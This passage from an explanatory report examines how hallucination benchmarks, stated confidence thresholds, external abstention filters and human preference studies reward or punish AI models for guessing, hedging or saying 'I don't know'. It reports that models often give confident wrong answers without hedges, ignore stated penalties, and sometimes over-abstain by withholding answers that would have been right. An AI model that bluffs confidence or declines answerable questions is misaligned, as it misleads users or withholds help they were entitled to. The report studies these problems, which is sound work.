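points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

The following values are calculated from this formula and the version 1.1 results:

| Model | From accuracy | From hallucination rate | Total |
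|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5.9 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always answers, 40% right | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The index therefore rewards caution. Carbon scores about 2 points higher than Fable despite being less accurate, and a program that always abstains scores higher than one that answers every question and gets 40% right.

But the formula inherits the faults of the hallucination rate. Take a model that is right on 68% of the questions, wrong on 22% and abstains on 10%, which is close to Fable's results. If it correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. It would also lose 0.11 points, because fewer questions in the denominator would raise its hallucination rate from 68.8% to 71.0%. Its score would therefore fall by about 0.01 points. The net score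 would have been the better choice for the index, since a right answer always adds a point.

AA-Omniscience is also a small part of the overall score. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam in which wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. The coding and science tests also mostly count successes, which is reasonable for tasks where a failed attempt does little harm.

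### Other scores that reward abstention

Anthropic reports net scores on factual questions in its system cards, its published documents on the abilities and risks of new models. This matters for the argument about incentives because developers present their own models in system cards, and a net score there counts wrong guesses against the model.

Google's SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, uses a different measure called the F-score. Wei and colleagues had already used it for SimpleQA itself. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions that the model attempted. This works out as

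F = 2 × right / (1 + right + wrong)

The F-score deducts no points for a wrong answer, but each one lowers the score by making the denominator larger. On the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published, gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) has an F-score of 0.30 and o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) has 0.24. The more cautious model scores higher, as it does with a small error penalty.

The confidence threshold is low, though, and depends on the model. Another guess raises the F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The threshold is 15% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 40% for a model with an F-score of 0.80. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest for weak models, which make the most errors. Jackson and colleagues chose the net score partly because it penalises wrong answers more heavily than the F-score does.

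FACTS, a set of factuality tests that Google launched in December 2025, is less of a change. Its main score at launch was average accuracy, so an abstention on a factual question still earned no points.

Longer work needs a different scoring method because one report can contain hundreds of claims. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a document that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. But the lowest possible score is zero, so a model that submits a doubtful document can't score worse than one that submits nothing.

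### Who sets the penalty

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer is simple, but no calculation shows that it is the right size. Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models should never make up factual information, while failed attempts at tasks like coding can be useful. By that standard the penalty is too low, since an answer with a 51% chance of being right still has a positive expected score.

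Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, call the penalty harsh, because always abstaining would have ranked so high, and suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point. In the April 2026 results, this would move GPT-5.5 up to second place with about 38.5, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at about 36. On version 1.1, Carbon would lose its lead over Fable, and the two would be about level at 56 and 57.

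No single penalty suits every use, so the best a benchmark can do is publish the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let people apply their own penalty. Few readers will calculate the share of wrong answers themselves, even when they can do so from accuracy and the hallucination rate.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

An error in the answer key does more damage when the benchmark deducts points for wrong answers. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that gives the correct answer loses a point, one that abstains gets 0, and one that makes the same mistake as the key gains a point.

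Ambiguous questions are unfair to models that abstain for good reason. An early draft of one AA-Omniscience question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, although many cases have addressed it. The question-writing program detected the ambiguity and narrowed the question to a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, a British court of appeal. If such a question remained in the benchmark, a model that asked for more context would get 0, while one that happened to name the expected case would get 1.

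Selecting hard questions probably makes this worse. A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because good models keep failing it, so it is more likely to be selected. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of the questions in SimpleQA were faulty. If the same were true of version 1.1, those questions could account for more than half of Carbon's wrong answers, and differences between the most cautious models may partly reflect errors in the answer key.

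The graders' instructions also make some odd distinctions. When AA-Omniscience launched, they listed "1.5" as incorrect for a version of the NumPy software whose full number is 1.5.0, although they also described the answer as "correct but incomplete". That answer loses a full point, while rounding 24.8 to 25 scores zero.

### Over-cautious models

The net score gives 0 for an abstention whether or not the model could have answered correctly, so over-abstention is hard to see. A model that gets 59% right and abstains on 37% may have reached the limits of its knowledge, or it may be withholding answers that are mostly right.

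If a model abstains on 37 out of 100 questions and its best guesses would be right half of the time, answering those questions would leave its net score unchanged. If its guesses would be right 70% of the time, answering would add about 15 points. Accuracy also leaves out correct answers that the model could have given but didn't, though Jackson and colleagues use it to measure what a model knows.

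A tester could find out whether a cautious model abstains on the right questions by asking the skipped questions again and requiring an answer. The experiment on the "Unknown" option described earlier did this with a multiple-choice test, but few leaderboards do. Counting safety refusals separately would also help, because AA-Omniscience grades any refusal as "not attempted". A model that declines a medical question on policy grounds gets the same grade as one that declines because it doesn't know the answer.

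### Hedged answers

AA-Omniscience has four grades, but none specifically for hedged answers. The "partially correct" grade covers answers with missing or excess detail, not answers that express doubt.

The graders' instructions at launch include one hedged reply, to the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it doesn't know who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions count this as not attempted because the model says it doesn't know. They don't cover "I think it was Carl Ginet, but I am not sure", which names a single answer and could pass as correct.

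Whether a wrong name loses a point can therefore depend on how the hedge is worded. If "I don't know, but it could be X" always scores 0, a model that is 30% sure should use that phrase, since a flat answer would lose 0.4 points on average. This is sensible because the user gets a lead to check and a clear warning. But a model that is 80% sure gives up 0.6 points on average by hedging this way. A grader that is lenient about wording would also let a model avoid the penalty by adding the phrase to doubtful answers, while still giving the same false names.

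The prompt asks for only the answer, which probably keeps such replies rare. The results are good evidence of whether models abstain, but very weak evidence of whether they hedge well when a user asks an ordinary question.

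## Stating the penalty in the question

The AA-Omniscience prompt tells a model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. This doesn't determine whether a model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring in the question. A rubric is open if the question states it and closed otherwise.

### One model, several thresholds

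The preprint and the *Nature* version word the rubric differently, and Moon reproduces both. The preprint's rubric is a sentence with an instruction to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, and it lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". The *Nature* rubric is a short note after the question, which says to abstain if the chance of being right is below 75% and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. When there is no penalty, the note says never to abstain and to guess if unsure.

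Suppose a model is 95% sure of one answer, 80% sure of another and 40% sure of a third. It should give all three when there is no penalty for errors, the first two at a penalty of 3 (a threshold of 75%), and only the first at a penalty of 9 (a threshold of 90%). A model with a fixed level of caution can't make the best choice at all three penalties. If the question states the penalty, one model can get the best score at every penalty by guessing when a wrong answer scores the same as a blank and abstaining more often when the penalty is high.

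Stating the penalty also makes it less important to agree on the right one. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers would struggle to agree on a hidden threshold, just as students would complain about an exam with an unspecified deduction for errors. If the question states the threshold, the grading is fair even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

### Four models on SimpleQA

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the notes published with their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a closed rubric, and again with open rubrics for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Because the closed rubric doesn't state the penalty, the researchers rescored the same closed-rubric answers at each penalty.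 GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The experiment cost about $2,800.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, and if the answers disagree, the system replies "I don't know". Suppose a model names the right person 80% of the time and otherwise produces a different wrong name each time. Both answers will be right 64% of the time, and wrong answers will never match. The check therefore lowers accuracy from 80% to 64% but removes every error. At a penalty of 1, the score rises from 60 to 64 per 100 questions, and at a penalty of 3 it rises from 20 to 64. The check doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

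With the closed rubric, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. With open rubrics, it raised the models' scores at all three error penalties (1, 3 and 9). This is the experiment's best support for changing the scoring, because a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below a program that always abstains, so fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. SimpleQA is unusually hard, but the results show that stating the threshold didn't make the models keep to it.

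An open rubric can also show that a cautious model can answer more questions correctly than its accuracy suggests. In the comparison described earlier, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When Kalai and colleagues reran the two models with an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher. It had left about 63% of the questions unanswered in the first run, so if o4-mini's accuracy stayed the same, GPT-5-mini needed to get only about 7% of those right to overtake it. o4-mini had already answered nearly every question, so the instruction could add little to its score. Its original lead came from guessing more often, and a leaderboard using the closed rubric would have made it look like the more knowledgeable model.

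### What it takes to follow a threshold

A model that abstains often may still be ignoring the threshold. Moon, an independent researcher, examined this in a November 2026 preprint. Moon gives three requirements for following a stated threshold profitably:

1. The model can reply with an abstention.
2. It compares the threshold with a probability of being right.
3. It has a usable estimate of that probability, and uses it.

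Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three post-training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions and the *Nature* wording, with or without a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
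|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the checkpoints' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

At 93%, abstention had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold increased this by at most 3.4 points. The extra line both names the abstention and restricts the form of the reply, but the restriction doesn't seem to raise abstention. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%, while a line that only gave permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%.

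#### Decisions that no fixed belief can explain

Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, its confidence in its answer should be below 50%, so it should also decline at 0.9. Declining at 0.5 but answering at 0.9 is inconsistent unless the model's confidence changed in between. This test works without knowing the model's confidence or whether that confidence is accurate.

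Without the extra line, checkpoints made such inconsistent decisions on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, with an average of 13.5%. Some of these could be noise, and stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence. The figures also depend on what counts as an abstention. When Moon counted only replies that declared an abstention in the first sentence, the rate was at most 2.3% for three of the four model families, and 32% to 54% for the fourth, OLMo 3.

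Passing the test doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold. With the extra line, decisions were nearly always consistent, because a model that abstains on almost everything has few chances to be inconsistent. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. It got 32% of those right when told never to abstain. The model may have estimated that each answer was less than 50% likely to be right, which would make its abstentions consistent but not very useful.

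#### Giving the model the probability

A model might also fail because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tried to rule this out by showing each checkpoint its own answer with a stated probability of being right, such as 80%, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, a model should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9.

On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. The score rose to 0.182 when the prompt referred to an unspecified quiz question instead of giving the real question and answer. Some checkpoints seem to have relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the low score doesn't prove that they misunderstood the rule.

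Larger models did better at this task, but raising the threshold had little effect on how often they abstained. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31. When they answered questions themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

Moon worked alone, with small models and short questions. Moon fixed the main hypotheses and tests before the main run, but much of the record of this is Moon's own. The grading looks sound, since the model judge agreed with checked human labels on 97% of a random sample of 240 replies. The results are strong evidence that a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following a threshold, but weaker evidence about the best commercial models. On a sample from SimpleQA Verified, none of the four final versions abstained detectably more at a threshold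 of 0.9 than at 0.75, while the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

### Stated stakes in larger models

But larger models don't always respond to a stated penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, using a method called RiskEval. They stated the error penalty in the prompt and raised it as high as 100, at which point a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

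Stating the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. They still answered nearly every question from Humanity's Last Exam, where most of them were usually wrong. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use that stated confidence to decide whether to abstain, the effect was negligible. Ravikumar describes a similar failure reported by Yin and colleagues, who found that instructions in the prompt did little to stop models from invoking tools they didn't have.

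Two features of the RiskEval prompt may have made abstention less likely. The models saw only the penalty and had to work out the threshold. The prompt also asked for their "best answer" and a confidence level, which a model could read as a request to answer. Both features could explain part of the difference from the *Nature* experiment, whose prompts stated the threshold, but they don't justify answering at a penalty of 100 when a model has little idea of the answer.

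Two other studies, which Moon summarises, found that models adjusted only partly to stated thresholds or penalties. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) told large models what confidence threshold to use, and the models abstained more as it rose. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, which would be right only if its chance of answering correctly was below 10% on each of those questions. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Wu and colleagues who ran the training experiment described earlier, stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but their choices did not maximise their scores. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

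#### Rewarding abstention instead

A stated reward for abstaining may have more effect than a stated penalty for errors. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combined three things in one prompt: a request for the model's confidence, a list of payoffs, and five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Their standard payoffs were 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. In general, if a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and an abstention earns c, answering pays when

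p > (b + c)/(a + b)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%.

Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess after every abstention to see which abstentions had avoided a wrong answer. They then varied the payoffs for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
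|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty for an error by a hundred left GPT-5 mini's behaviour almost unchanged, while multiplying the reward for abstention by a hundred changed it a lot, but still not enough. In the last row, an abstention earns 40 points and a right answer only 1, so the model should always abstain, yet it gave 68% of its right answers. The model seems to respond to the mention of a large reward for abstaining without calculating which choice earns the most points.

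Moon's results don't necessarily conflict with this. The *Nature* wording also states a reward for abstaining, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 barely mattered, but Moon suggests that whether an abstention earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The changes also differ greatly in size, since 0.9 is still less than the point for a right answer.

Other parts of the prompt had effects as large as those of the payoffs. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with the full I-CALM prompt, 76% without the payoffs, and 25% without the request for its confidence. Simply telling Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of questions it answered from 96% to 0.2%. The model avoided nearly all errors but also withheld more than 99% of the answers that would have been right. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 45% of the questions, withholding 69% of its wrong answers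 and 20% of its right ones.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program, instead of the model, can apply the threshold t. The model answers every question and gives a confidence, and the program shows the answer only if the confidence is above t. Because the program only compares the confidence with t, raising t can never increase coverage.

Wang and colleagues calculated the scores that would have resulted if a program had done this using their models' stated confidence. The table shows some of their results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. They divided each score by 1 + L so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate the average.

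| Model | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 |

All ten models scored higher when the program decided, but none scored above zero, so always abstaining would still have been better. Gemini 3 Flash was about 89% confident on average and had a calibration error of 0.50, so many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its stated confidence averaged only 51%, so a threshold above 90% withheld most of its answers. The gains show that stated confidence contained information the models weren't using, though not that it was good enough to make answering such hard questions worthwhile.

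An external threshold therefore needs well-calibrated confidence. Moon obtained it by showing each checkpoint its own answer in a new conversation and asking whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" was not reliable by itself, so Moon corrected it using questions with known answers. For example, if only 60% of answers with a raw value of 95% are right, the corrected value is 60%.

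The next table compares this method with the extra "I abstain" line from Moon's first experiment. Gains are in points per question above the score for always abstaining. A right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0.

| Threshold | Answered, extra line | Answered, external threshold | Gain, extra line | Gain, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
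| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The external threshold responded to t as it should. It was clearly better at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A program that showed every right answer and no wrong ones would have gained 0.237 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.119 at 0.75. The external threshold achieved about 39% of that gain at 0.5 but only about 10% at 0.75, since controlling when answers are shown can't improve how well a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

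The correction also depends on the questions used to make it. For these results, Moon took them from the same set as the test questions. When Moon corrected the confidence with TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the external threshold let through too many wrong answers at 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. When Moon corrected with PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious, though still better than the extra line at 0.5. A company whose users ask about unfamiliar subjects could therefore get more errors than its threshold implies. The company would also need questions with known answers and an extra query for every reply.

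A well-designed prompt may sometimes be better than an external threshold at choosing which questions to answer. Zong and colleagues compared their prompt, I-CALM, with a threshold on stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same share of questions. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. They report that I-CALM was 28.7% better on average across three models. It was 78% better for Llama 3 8B, the weakest of the three, and 16% better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 8% worse for GPT-5 mini. The comparison didn't include corrected confidence of the kind that Moon used.

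The two-answer check in the *Nature* experiment also leaves the decision to a program. It needs no stated confidence and no questions with known answers, but it doubles the number of replies the model must write, and its strictness doesn't change with the penalty. A developer could make it stricter for larger penalties by asking for more answers and requiring more of them to match, but this would take more computation.

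### Users who state no threshold

People who ask a chatbot for a film's release date don't say how confident it should be before answering. A model could therefore do very well with open rubrics and still guess whenever the rubric is missing. Developers could train this behavior by accident, since the model would be able to recognize a test from the note that states the threshold. Learned abstention can depend closely on wording. Moon's fine-tuned OLMo 3 went back to answering almost everything when the prompt asked for a short reply.

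Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold makes a test fair and lets it measure whether a model can adjust its caution. They say the threshold can also go in the system message, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. A developer could then set a high threshold for a medical chatbot without involving its users, or a threshold of zero for a quiz game.

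This answers the objection for products with one clear purpose, but only if the model follows the instruction. The models tested so far do so only partly or not at all. It works less well for a general chatbot, where one conversation can move from a made-up acronym to the weight limit of a lift, and the model has to judge how much harm a mistake would do. An open rubric doesn't test that judgement, because it supplies the answer.

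Closed-rubric results are therefore still necessary. If a benchmark published them next to its open-rubric scores, readers could easily identify a model that does well only when the question states the penalty. This would require no new questions for Humanity's Last Exam and similar tests, only a grader that separates abstentions from wrong answers.

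## Whether people prefer confident answers

Even when people state no threshold, they can reward or punish a chatbot's guesses through their votes and ratings. Studies of how they react to confident and hedged answers measure four different things:

- preference: which of two replies a person picks, or how satisfied she is with one
- trust: how much faith she says she has in the system or its answers
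- reliance: whether she adopts the answer or goes to check it
- decision quality: whether her own final answer is right

A hedge that warns a user away from a false answer may make her like the chatbot less and still help her make a better decision. Leaderboards and reward models use preferences, so proof that hedges help people wouldn't show that people vote for hedged answers.

### Trust, reliance and right answers

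Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured the last three in one experiment. In September 2023 they gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot, and could also search the web. The AI was right on half the questions.

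One of these groups saw no hedges. For another, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
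|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

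The first-person hedge lowered trust and reliance but raised the share of right answers by 8.9 percentage points, almost to the level of the group without AI. These differences were all statistically significant. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects, none significant in this comparison, and it didn't discourage people from using the system.

The benefit may have come more from general caution than from the hedges on particular answers. People who saw first-person hedges did about as well on the unhedged answers (73.6% right) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). When an unhedged answer was wrong, they got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

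Later papers sometimes conflate these measures. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites Kim and colleagues and another study as showing that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports only the claim about accuracy. Its hedges were unreliable by design, and the first-person ones made people less willing to use the system.

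In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw only the opening of each AI reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. Participants relied on confident openings, such as "I'm certain it's", and plain ones, such as "The answer is", equally often, nearly 90% of the time. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

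A model therefore only has to leave out hedges to be believed, even if it doesn't claim certainty. Models usually leave them out. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and only 2.1% used assertive wording.

### Whether the hedges are in the right place

Hedges can make people more careful even when they are placed at random, but they should help more when they mark the answers that are wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a 50-round game. In each round, players saw an AI's answer, chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. The payoffs matched net score, with looking the answer up treated as abstaining.

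When the AI hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, players made the best choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They relied on those answers 73% of the time, and their choices were still only 86% right in the rounds where the AI's wording matched its accuracy. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead and recovered almost completely, to 98%. Confident wrong answers therefore did more lasting harm than hedged right ones, although each group had only 25 people and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth.

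*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares ideal hedges with a model's own. When the researchers added hedges to only the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the right turns hardly changed. The AI itself hedged on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones, and its hedges had no significant effect. Acceptance of the wrong turns it hedged did drop from 57% to 41%, so a larger study might have found a significant effect.

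Models' ordinary hedges only weakly predict their mistakes. According to *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A user who rejected every hedged answer would still accept three-quarters of the wrong ones.

Users may also struggle to learn what a model's hedges mean. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models the same questions repeatedly and estimated each model's confidence in a sentence from how often its other replies contradicted that sentence. They then calculated the average confidence for each phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set but by 0.26 on other sets. A user who has learned how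 much confidence "probably" signals on trivia can't assume that it signals the same confidence on a medical question.

Other ways of showing uncertainty can make people rely more on a model. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions using fixed replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole reply, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often, and scores for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues' finding therefore supports a plainly worded first-person hedge but may not extend to other ways of expressing uncertainty.

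### Which reply people pick

The main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who searched for hedges in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so about 53% of the hedged texts were rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

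Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, but the data don't separate the effect of hedging from that of accuracy. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so an annotator who cared only about accuracy would also reject more of them. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices may not be human. The difference is also small, and annotators didn't favor answers that expressed certainty but seem to have liked plain statements best.

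The reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues had it score unfinished replies, such as "I think it's", to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for training reward models, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain one, which is more lopsided than anything in the annotators' choices. The test used sentence fragments and a single model from 2023 or earlier, and researchers have since tested other models with complete replies.

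In a newer study of abstentions, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in October 2025. For each question, the researchers had a model write a correct answer and then a false one based on it. Some participants also saw replies that declined to answer, either without a reason or with the explanation that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information.

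People were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the abstentions. They preferred the false answers to the abstentions even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Some may have taken an unexplained "I'm unable to answer that question" for a refusal on policy grounds. The researchers also chose the questions, so a false answer probably did participants little harm.

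The evidence that people dislike abstentions is good, but it comes from ratings of single replies rather than votes. The direct evidence on hedges is old because the preference datasets date from 2023 or earlier. None of these studies asked people to choose between two replies that differed only in a hedge.

### An illustration: how often must a voter notice errors?

Suppose a voter compares a confident guess with "I don't know". She picks the guess unless she notices that it's wrong. The guess is right with probability p, and if it's wrong, she notices with probability d. The guess then loses the vote with probability

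(1 − p)d

Abstaining wins more votes only if this is above one half.

| Chance that the guess is right (p) | Abstaining wins more votes if d is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | never |

Votes of this kind are equivalent to an error penalty. Give the guess 1 point for winning the vote and −1 for losing it. Its expected score is

1 − 2(1 − p)d = p − (2d − 1)(1 − p)

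The right-hand side is the expected score of an answer when the penalty L is 2d − 1. A voter who notices every error therefore creates the same incentive as net score, and one who notices half creates the same incentive as accuracy-only scoring. If the voter notices fewer than half, the penalty is negative, so a wrong answer earns points and voting encourages guessing even more than an accuracy benchmark does.

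The medical experiment gives a rough idea of d for hard questions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedges, people still reached the right one 33% of the time. If d were 0.33, the penalty would be −0.34, and even a guess certain to be wrong would win about two-thirds of the votes against "I don't know". On easier questions, or ones whose answer the voter already knows, d could be much higher.

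The illustration would be kinder to abstentions if it allowed for voters who might mistake a right answer for a wrong one, and for Chatbot Arena's options to declare a tie or mark both replies as bad. But it also favors abstentions by assuming that a voter who notices an error always prefers "I don't know", and the ratings collected by Nahar and colleagues suggest that some voters don't. If only half of the voters who notice an error switch to the abstention, it can never win a majority.

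### When people can check the answer or pay for mistakes

Ulmer and colleagues review research finding that confident human speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge is more resilient. If this also holds for chatbots, users who vote right after reading a reply may favour a confident answer that they would rate lower after finding it was wrong.

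People also treat AI advice differently when they have something at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They gave right answers about a third as often as people without it and were nearly twice as confident.

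When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people without the AI. The experiments tested whether people follow confident advice, not whether they would prefer a hedged reply. But the results suggest that votes collected without stakes overstate how much people value a confident answer when a mistake would have consequences for them.

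Expert raters should notice more errors, which would raise d. But in the illustration, an expert who noticed 90% of errors would still favour any guess with more than a 44% chance of being right. None of these experiments compared experts with laypeople on the same replies, so it is unknown how much expertise helps.

The experiments also didn't test questions of opinion. They used factual questions, and Nahar and colleagues deliberately skipped polarising topics such as politics and religion. When a question has no agreed answer, a voter has no error to notice and might see a hedge as a sign of fairness instead of ignorance, so the evidence against hedges shouldn't be applied to such questions.

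### Would users leave a cautious assistant?

Wei Xing argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that the remedy Kalai and colleagues propose would drive users away. He writes that people used to confident answers would probably abandon ChatGPT quickly if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries.

Nahar and colleagues found that people were slightly less satisfied on average with a system that occasionally declined to answer and explained why than with one that never declined. Explanations made occasional abstentions more acceptable but didn't help when abstentions were frequent. People rated the answers a cautious system did give as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. People with a strong need for definite answers judged the cautious systems more harshly and were worse at telling false answers from correct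 ones.

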